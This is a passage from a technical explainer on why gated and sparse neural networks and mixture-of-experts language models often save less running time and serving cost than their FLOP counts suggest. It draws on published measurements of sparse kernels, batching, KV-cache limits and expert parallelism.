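A mixture-of-experts router skips whole small networks. Gates and activation functions usually switch off much smaller pieces, often single neurons, and a different set for every input. Standard software has no quick way to skip such pieces, so a model's counted FLOPs can fall while the chip does as much work as before. Several teams have written special programs that do skip them and save real time, though running time usually falls by a smaller proportion than FLOPs.

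### Why a closed gate can save nothing

The simplest way to close a gate is to multiply the unit's output by zero. The program still computes every unit and passes the whole vector to the next layer, which multiplies the zeros like any other numbers. Choi points out that this need not save any arithmetic. To save arithmetic, the program has to select the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to open units and multiply only those.

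Skipping idle neurons is inefficient when they are scattered, because chips read memory in blocks and apply one instruction to many numbers at a time. Suppose a program can skip a block of eight neurons only if all of them are idle. If 60% of the neurons are idle, at random positions, the program can skip fewer than 2% of the blocks. If 90% are idle, it can skip 43%. Batching reduces the savings further, because each input activates different units, so the inputs can't share one smaller matrix.

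The gate also adds operations, because the program has to score the units, compare the scores with a threshold and apply the result. In a small network, launching an operation can take longer than doing its arithmetic, so these extra operations can cancel the time saved by skipping units.

During training, the program must compute even the units that a gate like Choi's closes. Training has to estimate whether opening a closed gate would have reduced the error, and that estimate depends on what its unit would have produced.

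Even teams with fast sparse code sometimes report savings that their runs did not achieve. Lomeli and colleagues, whose work at Meta is discussed below, compared sparse and dense models during reinforcement learning on maths problems. They plotted accuracy against estimated FLOPs, but the code for those runs still did the multiplications for every neuron.

### DynamicGate-MLP on the clock

Choi timed six versions of a small network on PBMC3k, a data set of gene activity in blood cells. The table gives averages over three runs.

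| Network | MACs (millions) | Fewer MACs | Time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated baseline | 2.51 | – | 7.20 | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 2.51 | 0% | 7.75 | 92.5% |
| Pruned | 1.25 | 50% | 3.31 | 92.2% |
| Gates | 0.99 | 61% | 8.32 | 92.6% |
| RigL | 0.63 | 75% | 9.61 | 93.3% |
| Gates and RigL | 0.54 | 78% | 11.24 | 92.4% |

The gated network needed 61% fewer MACs than the baseline but took 16% longer. RigL, which removes single connections, took 33% longer, and the two together took 56% longer. Only pruning saved time, cutting MACs by half and time by slightly more than half. Choi describes the pruning as structured, meaning it removes whole units and leaves a smaller network of ordinary dense matrices.

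The variation between runs suggests that the software did not skip closed units. The standard deviation of the gated network's MACs was 45% of the average, because the gates settled at very different openings, but the standard deviation of its time was only 3% of the average. If the program had skipped closed units, runs with more open gates should have taken noticeably longer.

Choi does not say whether these are training or inference times. Training is more likely, because Choi partly blames the slowdown on updating RigL's connection masks, which happens only in training. The dropout network also suggests training times, because it was 0.55 seconds slower than the baseline and dropout switches off random units only during training. However, that difference is within the variation between runs.

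If these are training times, they don't show how fast the gated network runs once trained. The pruned network's 3.31 seconds would also leave out the 7.20 seconds it takes to train the dense network, if Choi pruned a dense network that was already trained. It is also unclear which hardware was used, because the paper mentions Google Colab GPUs but the software environment it records has no GPU.

### Skipping neurons in groups

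If a program skips neurons in fixed groups, it can compute each group as a small dense matrix multiplication. Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, used this to speed up transformers already trained as dense models. They fine-tuned the model with a penalty that made more activations zero. Then, in each feed-forward layer, they put neurons with similar weights into equal-sized groups and trained a small router to predict how large each group's output would be.

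For each token, the layer runs only the groups whose predicted output is at least a set fraction of the largest predicted output, so the number of groups varies by token. The router selects the groups before the layer's matrices run, so no matrix has to run in full to find out what can be skipped. However, the router may predict wrongly and skip a group that matters.

Szatkowski and colleagues wrote their own GPU kernel for these layers. On an A100, they timed a layer with 24 groups of 128 neurons against a dense layer of 3,072 neurons. The grouped layer's run time was proportional to the number of groups that ran, with almost no overhead. At a setting that kept 99% of the original model's accuracy, it was almost three times as fast as the dense layer.

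The test conditions were favourable. The input was random noise. The router ran and its time was counted, but the program replaced its decisions with random ones, which spread the tokens evenly over the groups. Each batch held about 50,000 tokens, so every group had many tokens to process. The measurement covers a single layer, and a whole model would speed up less because the rest of its running time stays the same.

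### Skipping single neurons

Lomeli and colleagues work at the level of single neurons. Their method, model casting, starts from a model trained with SiLU, which produces no exact zeros. They replace SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and identical to SiLU for positive ones, then continue training.

A penalty on the size of the activations pushes more of them to zero. At each training step, the training program raises the penalty's weight by 3% if the share of zeros is below the target and lowers it by about 3% if the share is above. Developers can therefore choose the sparsity in advance. Switching to ReLU alone gave 76% zeros in tests, with no way to set the level.

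Each of the feed-forward layer's three matrices takes HD MACs per token. W₁ always runs in full, while zeros in a share s of the activations save that share of the work in W₂ and W₃. The FLOPs therefore fall by a factor of

3HD / (HD + 2(1 − s)HD) = 3 / (3 − 2s)

Arithmetic falls by a factor of 1.5 when half the activations are zero, 2.5 at 90% and 2.7 at 95%, and never by more than 3. At 90% sparsity, W₁ accounts for 83% of the remaining arithmetic, so more zeros save little.

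To raise this ceiling, Lomeli and colleagues made W₁ cheaper. They write it as

W₁ = G + UV

V shrinks the token's vector from D numbers to D/8, and U expands the result to the layer's full inner width. G is a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row, so multiplying by it only requires looking up one input per row. In their tests, models predicted text better with G than with U and V alone. They used the saved weights to widen W₂ and W₃, so the layer stores as many weights as before. They call this design LoPA gating.

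In most of their models H is 8/3 of D, so a standard layer takes 8D² MACs. With LoPA gating, the inner width grows to about 3.7D. The first matrix then takes 0.59D² MACs and the other two take 7.41D² when no activation is zero. The FLOPs fall by a factor of

8 / (0.59 + 7.41(1 − s))

which is 6.0 at 90% sparsity and approaches about 13.5 as s approaches 100%.

These sparse models are slightly worse than dense ones. A model with 5.79 billion parameters and 89% sparsity had a loss of 1.790 with the standard first matrix and 1.792 with LoPA gating, compared with 1.781 for a dense model given the same amount of training. A dense model with 0.81 billion parameters had a loss of 2.145. Interpolating between the two dense models suggests that a dense model about 6% or 7% smaller than the larger one would match the sparse models, so comparing at equal quality reduces the saving only slightly.

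The benefit depends on the starting model. LoPA gating needs training from scratch. When Lomeli and colleagues converted a finished model to it, the feed-forward layers could not grow to make up for the smaller first matrix, and the loss of the 5.79-billion-parameter model rose by 2.3%. They also applied casting with the standard first matrix to Alibaba's existing Qwen3-1.7B model. Its average on 12 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points relative to a version with the same extra training, and its score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell by 4.3 points.

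Methods that need no retraining save less. Two of them, top-p and TEAL, set small values to zero while a trained model runs. At equal loss, they cut feed-forward FLOPs by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Model casting with a target of 75% zeros cut those FLOPs by a factor of 2.0, or 3.2 with LoPA gating.

### From FLOPs to seconds

Lomeli and colleagues wrote sparse programs for GPUs and CPUs and timed the 5.79-billion-parameter model. The table gives the dense model's requirements divided by the sparse model's at 90% sparsity. All timings are for one token at a time.

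| What the figure measures | Standard first matrix | LoPA gating |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward FLOPs (calculated) | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Feed-forward time on a GPU, 32-bit numbers | 2.06 | 3.31 |
| Feed-forward time on a GPU, 16-bit numbers | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| Whole model's time on a CPU, 32-bit numbers | 1.53 | 1.88 |

When a GPU processes one token at a time, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and skipping neurons cuts the bytes it reads by the same factor as the FLOPs. If reading weights took all the time, the layers would run 2.5 and 6.0 times as fast.

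The shortfall seems to come from work that takes the same time at any sparsity, such as finding the active neurons and launching kernels. An overhead of 17% to 20% of the time the dense layer needs to read its 32-bit weights reproduces both 32-bit GPU figures. The same overhead predicts speedups of about 1.8 and 2.5 with 16-bit numbers, close to the measured 1.71 and 2.41. This is only a rough fit to the published figures, but it explains why sparsity saves less time with 16-bit numbers, because the weights take half as long to read while the overhead stays the same.

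It also explains why speedup grows more slowly than the FLOPs saving as sparsity increases. Going from 90% to 95% zeros with LoPA gating raised the FLOPs saving from 6.0x to 8.3x, but raised the measured speedup only from 3.31x to 3.90x.

Developers often run models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the 32-bit figures overstate the method's benefit. With 8-bit weights, the dense feed-forward layers ran 2.81 times as fast as with 32-bit weights. Adding sparsity and LoPA gating raised the speedup to 8.13 times, so together they contributed a factor of about 2.9. Using 4-bit weights raised the sparse layers' speedup only to 8.51 times.

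The CPU figures are lower because they cover the whole model, including attention, and sparsity speeds up only the feed-forward layers. Both figures would fit if the feed-forward layers took about 57% of the dense model's running time and sped up by the full FLOPs factor. The model could then run at most 2.3 times as fast, even if the feed-forward layers took no time at all. If they took a larger share of the dense model's time, they must have sped up by less than the FLOPs factor.

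Lomeli and colleagues do not report GPU times for the whole model. They note that tasks such as managing the KV cache and running Python code take a larger share of the running time on a GPU. A user would therefore see a smaller speedup than 2.06 or 3.31, but it is unclear how much smaller.

### Several tokens at once

Batching reduces the saving, because a sparse program can skip reading a neuron's weights only if the neuron is idle for every token in the batch. Lomeli and colleagues call the share of neurons idle across the whole batch the union sparsity.

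The measurements used the 5.79-billion-parameter model with LoPA gating, on unrelated prompts and on consecutive tokens of one text. Consecutive tokens are checked together in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens for the large model to check. The FLOPs factors are calculated and do not come from timed runs.

| Tokens processed together | Idle for all, unrelated prompts | FLOPs factor | Idle for all, consecutive tokens | FLOPs factor |
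|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 6.3 | 91.0% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 4.5 | 87.0% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 73.5% | 3.1 | 81.4% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 59.1% | 2.2 | 74.2% | 3.2 |
| 16 | 42.0% | 1.6 | 65.8% | 2.5 |
| 32 | 25.1% | 1.3 | 56.8% | 2.1 |

Union sparsity, the share of neurons idle for every token processed together, falls more slowly as tokens are added than it would if each token used a random set of neurons. With eight unrelated prompts, 59% of neurons were idle for all of them, compared with the 52% expected by chance. Consecutive tokens in one text share more active neurons, so speculative decoding keeps more of the saving.

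The saving shrinks quickly as batches grow to ordinary sizes. With 32 users, the feed-forward layers need only 1.3 times fewer FLOPs, even before counting any fixed overhead. Lomeli and colleagues therefore recommend the method for uses where one person is waiting for each token, such as interactive assistants, coding tools and on-device models.

Combining the method with a mixture of experts might help, because each expert processes only part of the batch. Lomeli and colleagues tried this on a model that uses two of eight experts per token, and reached 89% zeros inside the experts. The loss rose by 4.2%, far more than in their dense models, but was still slightly lower than with one expert per token (2.064 against 2.073). They did not time the sparse model.

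Grouping neurons also avoids the problem. In Szatkowski and colleagues' layers, the program sends each token only to the groups it uses, so the program doesn't have to run a group for every token when only some tokens use it.

### Gating attention heads

Gates can also control larger pieces, such as the heads of an attention layer, each of which compares its own queries and keys. *VGGT-Prime* (Arab, Wu et al., 2026) adds gates to the heads of VGGT, a transformer that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a set of photos. Some of VGGT's layers compare tokens from all the photos with each other, so their computation grows with the square of the number of photos.

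VGGT-Prime has a small router that estimates how much each attention head matters for the input. The heads with the highest estimates run full attention, those in the middle use an approximation that takes less compute, and the rest average their values. On average, 7.8% of the heads ran full attention.

The table gives the time in seconds to process a scene. It includes two earlier ways to speed up VGGT. FastVGGT merges similar tokens before attention, and SparseVGGT compares queries with fewer keys. The 20-photo scenes come from a different data set than the others.

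| Photos | VGGT | FastVGGT | SparseVGGT | VGGT-Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 90.1 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 19.2 |

VGGT-Prime is 4.7 times as fast as VGGT with 500 photos, but it saves almost no time with 20. The share of heads that ran full attention was nearly the same in the two data sets, about 9% and 10%, so the activation ratio alone would not have predicted the difference in speedup. The speedup changed because attention across photos takes up most of the running time only when there are many photos.

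SparseVGGT needs fewer FLOPs than FastVGGT and about as many as VGGT-Prime. But with 500 photos, it takes 20% longer than FastVGGT and 1.8 times as long as VGGT-Prime. Arab and colleagues attribute the extra time to the large number of small kernels that SparseVGGT launches.

That explanation fits the 20-photo scenes, where SparseVGGT is slower than the original VGGT, because launch overhead takes up a larger share of the running time on small inputs. It fits the larger scenes only if the number of launches grows with the number of photos. If the number of launches were fixed, SparseVGGT should have become faster relative to FastVGGT as the scenes grew, but it was slightly faster than FastVGGT with 100 photos and slower with 300 and 500. Arab and colleagues developed VGGT-Prime, but they ran SparseVGGT and FastVGGT from the published code on the same hardware.

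### When the proxy understates the saving

A FLOPs proxy can also be too low. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, Lin (2026) studied a 12-layer language model with 157.5 million parameters and gates in the last four layers. In each of these layers, half the tokens go through the full feed-forward network and the other half through a much smaller one. Lin trained only the gates and the smaller networks.

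Lin compared training the gates with and without extra labels that showed how much each token would benefit from the full layer. To produce a label, the program ran the token through the full layer, ran it again without the full layer, and compared the prediction errors. The table gives each method's training proxy, relative to a model without gates, and its training time for 20,000 steps on one V100 GPU.

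| Training method | Proxy for training compute | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| With extra labels | 1.527 | 2.87 hours |
| Without extra labels | 1.068 | 1.75 hours |
| Reduction | 30% | 39% |

Leaving out the labels also improved the model's predictions slightly. Lin attributes the gap between 30% and 39% to costs the proxy omits, namely kernel launches, data loading and the extra forward passes for the labels. Data loading cannot be the reason, because it should take about as long with either method and so would shrink the percentage saving. The extra passes are a more likely cause, because the proxy measures work in units of feed-forward layers, but a pass that produces labels also runs attention and the output layer.

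The saving comes from a training method that uses less compute, not from the gates. During training, the program ran both the full and the small layer for every token. The proxy was above 1 with either method, so the gated model took more compute to train than an ungated one.

The gates could save time only at inference, which Lin did not measure. The proxy for inference is about 0.55, which matches a 45% saving in the feed-forward work of the four gated layers alone. Half the tokens use the full layer, the other half use one that does 3% as much work, and the gate adds another 3%. The model's dimensions imply that generating a token takes about 156 million MACs, most of them in the output layer, which scores a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens. The gates save about 6 million MACs per token, or 4%.

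## Why does a model with few active parameters still cost a lot to serve?

Skipping whole experts avoids the software problems of skipping single neurons, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can still cost much more to serve than its active parameters suggest. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates serving costs on H100 GPUs rented at $2 an hour. Generating a million tokens costs $1.10 with DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, and $0.27 with Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters.

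In this calculation, 54 GPUs serve DeepSeek-V3 to 247 users, who each receive 116 tokens per second. Multiplying those tokens by the active weights takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, or 2% of the GPUs' peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Attention adds some arithmetic, but the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs. The costs are theoretical, though Erdil chose the balance between speed and price to match what commercial providers offered. The two models also differ in quality, so the comparison does not show which is better value.

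### Reading the experts

The server generates the next token for all users by running their latest tokens through the layers together. In an MoE layer, the GPU reads each chosen expert's weights and multiplies them by the tokens routed to that expert. Any token may need any expert, and the choice isn't known until the router has run, so all the experts have to be in GPU memory for fast generation. *MoE-CAP* timed the MoE-Infinity system and showed that moving some experts to cheaper storage slows generation.

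Reading weights takes longer than the arithmetic unless many tokens share each read. Let C be the chip's arithmetic rate in FLOPs per second, B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second and p the number of bytes per weight. Reading a weight takes p/B seconds, and using it for one token takes 2/C seconds. The two times are equal when each weight serves

b* = pC / 2B

tokens. For an H100 and 8-bit numbers, b* is about 300. A dense model reaches it with 300 users, because every token uses every weight. If an MoE model runs 8 of 256 experts per token, an average expert receives one token in 32, so it takes a batch of about 9,700 tokens to give each expert 300. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) derives the same condition for the newer B200 GPU, where it works out at about 9,000 tokens. The number depends on the model and the chip but not on how many chips share the work.

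*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold much higher, at 1,418 tokens per expert, for Qwen3-235B with 4-bit numbers on NVIDIA's GB200. Its formula uses a full byte for each 4-bit number. Using half a byte instead lowers the threshold to about 430, closer to the other estimates.

A smaller batch does not need to read every expert. Erdil gives a formula for how many it reads on average. If each token uses a share A of the N experts, the chance that a given token does not use a given expert is 1 − A. The chance that none of b tokens uses it is (1 − A)ᵇ, so the expected number of experts read is

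N × (1 − (1 − A)ᵇ)

Erdil writes s for the inverse of A. The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3, where N is 256 and A is 8/256. The last two columns assume one byte per weight and include the weights that every token uses, such as the shared expert.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read per layer | Tokens per expert read | Weights read (GB) | Weights read per token (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
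| 1 | 8 | 1.0 | 37 | 37 |
| 8 | 57 | 1.1 | 163 | 20 |
| 32 | 163 | 1.6 | 434 | 14 |
| 128 | 252 | 4.1 | 660 | 5.2 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 671 | 0.7 |

For a batch of 128 tokens, the machine reads 98% of the MoE model's weights, although each token uses only 5.5% of them. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would read 37 GB for the same batch, so the MoE model reads 18 times as much while doing about the same arithmetic. The two models read equal amounts only when they process one token at a time.

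The formula assumes that each token is routed independently and that all experts are equally likely to be used. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, so a small batch usually reads fewer different experts than the formula predicts.

### Cost per token and batch size

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, timed single MoE layers at NVIDIA. One layer came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses 6 of 384 experts per token. They spread the experts over eight B300 GPUs and divided the tokens evenly among the GPUs. The times include the time spent sending tokens between GPUs.

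| Tokens per GPU | Average tokens per expert | Layer time (µs) | Time per token on each GPU (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 37 | 37 |
| 16 | 2 | 71 | 4.4 |
| 128 | 16 | 183 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 32 | 207 | 0.81 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 354 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 1,185 | 0.29 |

The activation ratio is 1.6% in every row, but the time per token falls by a factor of 127. Most of the fall comes before each expert has about a hundred tokens, roughly in line with the break-even calculation. Going from 128 to 256 tokens per GPU barely changes the time spent on the experts' own computation (about 150 microseconds), because reading the weights is the limiting step.

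The table shows favourable conditions, because Li, Zhang and colleagues spread the tokens evenly over the experts. When they drew experts at random from a very uneven distribution, the busiest GPU had 1.9 times the average load at 1,024 tokens per GPU, and the layer took 619 microseconds instead of 354. With one token per GPU, a more uneven distribution made little difference. Software also affects the time. At 4,096 tokens per GPU, a DeepSeek program that sends data while it computes took 766 microseconds, 35% less than their own program.

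Providers limit batch sizes because users want their tokens quickly. Epoch AI, where Erdil worked on the cost model, explains the trade-off in its newsletter. To generate faster, a provider splits the model over more GPUs, which then exchange results more often. These exchanges take longer with larger batches, so the provider also reduces the batch size. Reading weights then takes longer than arithmetic, and the MoE model loses the benefit of its low active parameter count.

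A server can process thousands of prompt tokens at once, so the amount of arithmetic determines the cost, and having few active parameters still reduces it. Li, Zhang and colleagues put typical batches at thousands to tens of thousands of tokens for prompts, but at most a few hundred per GPU for generation.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb for generating text quickly with short contexts is that a model using one expert in eight costs about as much to serve as a dense model half its total size. Under the more general formula behind the rule, DeepSeek-V3 costs as much as a dense model with about 217 billion parameters, which is a third of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters but six times its active ones. The formula relies on a judgement about how much reading weights, the number of layers and communication each contribute to the cost, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

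### Room for the KV cache

Stored weights also limit the batch directly, because they share memory with the KV cache. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* gives the largest possible batch as the memory left over after the weights, divided by the memory each user needs. Leaving out small items such as working space, this is

largest batch = (total memory − weights) / (cache per token × context length)

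DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually small cache. Each of its 61 attention layers stores 576 numbers per token, for a total of 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Eight B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory, and the weights take 671 GB at one byte each, leaving 865 GB. The table gives the number of users that fit if this space holds only their caches, and the bytes the machine then reads for each generated token.

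| Context length (tokens) | Cache per user (GB) | Users that fit | Weights read per token (GB) | Cache read per token (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.58 | 1,502 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 131,072 | 9.2 | 93 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

A context 16 times as long cuts the batch to a sixteenth, so each read of the experts serves far fewer tokens. Each user's cache is also 16 times as large, and generating that user's next token requires reading all of it. Together, these raise the bytes read per token about sixteenfold, with the same number of active parameters. If the model had only its 37 billion active parameters to store, 1.7 times as many users would fit at either length.

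Other models have the same problem with larger caches. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model that stores about 360 KB per token. With a context of 100,000 tokens, each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache, which costs at least $6 per million tokens in GPU time alone. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* also simulated 32 B200 GPUs with contexts of 8,192 tokens. GPT-3, a dense 175-billion-parameter model with a very large cache, could serve only 124 users at once, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, could serve 7,360. A compressed cache can therefore make up for the space that the experts take.

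Memory capacity matters less when users want fast replies. Erdil points out that an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, so a provider that generates more than about 41 tokens per second per user cannot use all of that memory if it reads everything stored there for each token. A B200 takes the same time because it has more bandwidth as well as more memory. At 100 tokens per second, the eight B200s above could read at most 640 GB per token, less than the 671 GB of weights. To reach that speed, the provider would have to add GPUs, keep the batch small enough to leave some experts unread, or use speculative decoding, which can check several tokens in one pass.

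### Sending tokens between chips

When a model's experts are spread across several GPUs, every MoE layer needs two exchanges between them, one to send out the tokens and one to collect the results. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, these exchanges took 43% of the summed stage times with one token per GPU, 19% with 128 tokens and 45% with 4,096.

The share is high both with one token per GPU and with thousands, but for different reasons. With one token per GPU, the data would take less than a microsecond to travel, and nearly all the exchange time goes on fixed steps, such as confirming that every GPU has finished writing. With thousands of tokens, link speed determines the exchange time. Li, Zhang and colleagues reduced the fixed part by letting each GPU write tokens straight into the other GPUs' memory without announcing them first. At one token per GPU, this cut the combined time of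 both exchanges from 48 microseconds with DeepSeek's communication software to 17.

Elango and colleagues estimated that, for Qwen3-235B on 64 GPUs, communication could take nine times as long as arithmetic in large batches. Their estimate counts only one weight matrix per expert and assumes peak arithmetic speed. With the usual three matrices, the ratio falls to about three. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that communication took 0.83 times as long as the experts' computation at 4,096 tokens per GPU. The two studies cover different models and GPUs, but the measurement suggests that communication takes substantial time, though not always more than computation.

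### Spreading the experts more widely

Wide expert parallelism spreads one copy of the experts over many GPUs, often dozens. Each GPU then stores and reads fewer experts, and each expert receives tokens from more GPUs. If P GPUs each hold T tokens and each token activates a fraction A of the experts, an average expert receives P × T × A tokens. Going from 8 to 64 GPUs therefore gives each expert eight times as many tokens without making any GPU's batch larger.

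Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of spreading DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's experts over more GPUs on a 72-GPU GB200 rack. Each GPU held 48 experts when they used 8 GPUs and six when they used 64. At 128 tokens per GPU, the larger setup cut the layer's time from 182 to 103 microseconds with their software and from 179 to 87 with DeepSeek's. At one token per GPU, the time did not fall, because each GPU still read about six experts. They also expect no gain with very large batches, because each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic however many GPUs there are.

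NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* describes a similar method for DeepSeek-R1. In the company's tests, throughput per GPU was up to 1.8 times that of narrower arrangements, according to a summary on daily.dev.

Splitting a model's experts across GPUs requires a fast network between them. Each GPU can send 900 GB per second to others in its rack, but only about 100 GB per second through an ordinary network card. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts one exchange, with 128 tokens per GPU, at 17.65 microseconds on fast links and 151.8 microseconds on a slower network. With two exchanges in each of about 60 layers, that adds up to about 2 milliseconds per generated token on the fast links and 18 milliseconds on the slower network. At 50 tokens per second, exchanges on the slower network would take nearly all of the 20 milliseconds available for each token.

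Spreading the experts over more GPUs does not always raise throughput, even with fast links. The same paper simulated 256 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, either as one group or as eight groups of 32 that each stored all the experts. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, throughput was the same at the batch size where the hardware reaches full use. With 16,384 tokens, the single group had higher throughput, because storing the experts once left more memory for the KV cache. This held even when its links were a third as fast as those of the smaller groups.

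Uneven routing overloads GPUs more easily in the single group, where each GPU holds only one expert per layer and a popular expert's load falls entirely on its GPU. In the groups of 32, each GPU holds eight experts per layer, and their loads partly average out. With strongly uneven routing, the load imbalance was 6.13 times as high in the single group as in the groups of 32. NVIDIA's method includes a load balancer to reduce this imbalance.

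### LatentMoE

Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA changed the model instead of the serving system. The time to read an expert grows with the width of the token vector, d, times the expert's inner width, m. The time to send tokens grows with d times the number of experts per token, K. They argue that quality depends mainly on K × m, so d is the safest of the three to reduce.

In the LatentMoE design, one matrix compresses each token's vector before it goes to the experts, and another expands their combined results. Because the experts work only on compressed vectors, compressing by a factor of four cuts both the size of each expert and the data sent per chosen expert to a quarter. In tests on a model with 16 billion total parameters, quality held up at compression factors of up to four, provided the model had four times as many experts to choose from.

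A developer can use the saving in two ways. One is to keep K, the number of active experts, the same, which reduces active parameters and communication. The other, which Elango and colleagues recommend, is to raise K about fourfold, so that reading and communication stay about the same and the saving goes toward quality. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives an example that activates 22 of 512 experts instead of 6 of 128 and compresses vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.

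The three models were trained for a trillion tokens. Each has about 73 billion total parameters and combines attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state. Scores are percentages on benchmarks for general knowledge (MMLU), programming and mathematics.

| Model | Active parameters | MMLU | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 8.09bn | 70.1 | 52.0 | 78.3 |
| LatentMoE, more experts per token | 8.02bn | 72.1 | 55.1 | 80.2 |
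| LatentMoE, same number per token | 5.91bn | 71.3 | 53.1 | 77.0 |

They then measured the recommended version's throughput on two H100 GPUs, in tokens per second per GPU.

| Requests at once | Standard MoE | LatentMoE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206.6 | 181.6 | −12% |
| 4 | 509.8 | 528.5 | +4% |
| 16 | 1,204.6 | 1,130.8 | −6% |
| 64 | 1,549.3 | 1,569.6 | +1% |
| 128 | 1,725.9 | 1,625.8 | −6% |

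LatentMoE was more accurate than the standard model and ran at about the same speed or slightly slower. Its smaller experts mean smaller matrix multiplications, which GPUs run less efficiently, and Elango and colleagues expect better software to close the gap. They did not publish timings for the version with fewer active parameters, which should save the most time. The test also used only two GPUs, which need far less communication than a large serving system, so it could not show much of the benefit of sending less data.

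The paper's larger speedups, of 1.24 to 3.46 times, come from simulations comparing a trillion-parameter LatentMoE model with a standard model estimated to need 1.35 trillion parameters for the same accuracy. Elango and colleagues based that estimate on a curve fitted to the MMLU scores of six dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so the speedups depend on extending the curve far beyond its data. Without this accuracy adjustment, the simulated speeds of the trillion-parameter models differed by at most about 9%.

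The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Revisiting Efficiency–Accuracy Scaling in Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the design in one of NVIDIA's released models. Other developers have adopted the idea. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. It uses 16 of 896 experts per token and halves its vectors from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process them.

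### Alloc-MoE

Another way to lower the cost is to use fewer experts per token in an already trained model. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Alloc-MoE*, treat the number of expert activations per token, summed over all layers, as a budget. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 26 MoE layers and uses 6 of 64 experts in each, so its full budget is 156. They tested budgets of 130, 104, 78 and 52.

The method first divides the allowed expert activations among the layers. It measures how much the model's predictions worsen when a layer uses fewer experts, then searches for the division that worsens them least overall. Within each layer, every token keeps its highest-scoring expert. The remaining activations go to the token-expert pairs with the highest router scores in the batch, so tokens whose scores are spread over several experts get more experts.

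At half the budget, 78 activations, Alloc-MoE averaged 45.5 over language, reasoning and maths tasks. The model scored 43.9 with three experts per token in every layer and 46.1 with five. Alloc-MoE therefore recovered most of the quality lost by cutting every layer to three experts.

On one H100 serving eight requests at a time, halving the number of experts activated per token made prompt processing 1.15 times as fast and generation 1.34 times as fast. The expected-experts formula helps explain why the gains are small and unequal. Each generation step processes eight tokens, and the halving reduces the average number of experts read per layer from 35 to 20, or about 40%. The prompts had 32 tokens each, so the prompt batch held 256 tokens and read practically all 64 experts per layer with or without the halving.

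The same would happen in generation with a larger batch. With 128 users, the model would read 64 experts per layer at the full budget and 63.9 at half, so halving the activations would save arithmetic but almost no weight reading. It would also save communication if the experts were spread across several GPUs, but Liu and colleagues timed only one GPU and did not model communication.

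## Would a dense model of equal quality be cheaper to serve?

A dense model that matched an MoE model in quality would have more active parameters but usually fewer weights in total. A machine generating text quickly spends most of its time reading weights and caches, so the dense model could cost less to run despite doing several times as much arithmetic. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, March 2026), by two researchers at the chipmaker AMD, makes the strongest case for this. It concludes that MoE may be best used to save training compute, and that developers could then convert the finished model into a dense one for use.

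### The qs inequality

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena define s as the activation ratio, the share of experts that each token uses, and q as the size of an equally good dense model divided by the MoE model's active size. If a dense model needs 50 billion parameters to match an MoE model that uses 10 billion per token, q is 5.

Let W be the size of all the experts in bytes, and suppose the server generates one token for each of B users at a time. A token uses sW bytes of expert weights. Each expert serves Bs tokens on average, so the reading per token is

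MoE: sW / (Bs) = W / B

The dense model has q × sW bytes of weights, and all B tokens use all of them:

dense: qsW / B

Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(qs). The MoE model therefore reads more weights per token whenever

qs < 1

The dense model has qs times as many weights as the whole MoE model, so this condition requires only that the dense model have fewer weights.

The derivation assumes that the batch is large enough to use every expert. By Erdil's formula for the number of experts a batch reads, with q = 5 and 8 of 256 experts per token, the MoE model reads less than the dense one for batches of up to five tokens. A single user on a home computer runs batches this small. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) makes this point for Qwen3-235B, whose idle experts take up storage but no bandwidth. At the paper's 4-bit size of 134 GB, the model reads about 13 GB per token for its 22 billion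 active parameters. A dense model with five times as many parameters, 110 billion, would read 63 GB.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena add a second penalty on a shared server. The MoE model's extra weights leave less memory for the KV cache, which makes the batch smaller.

### The modelled results

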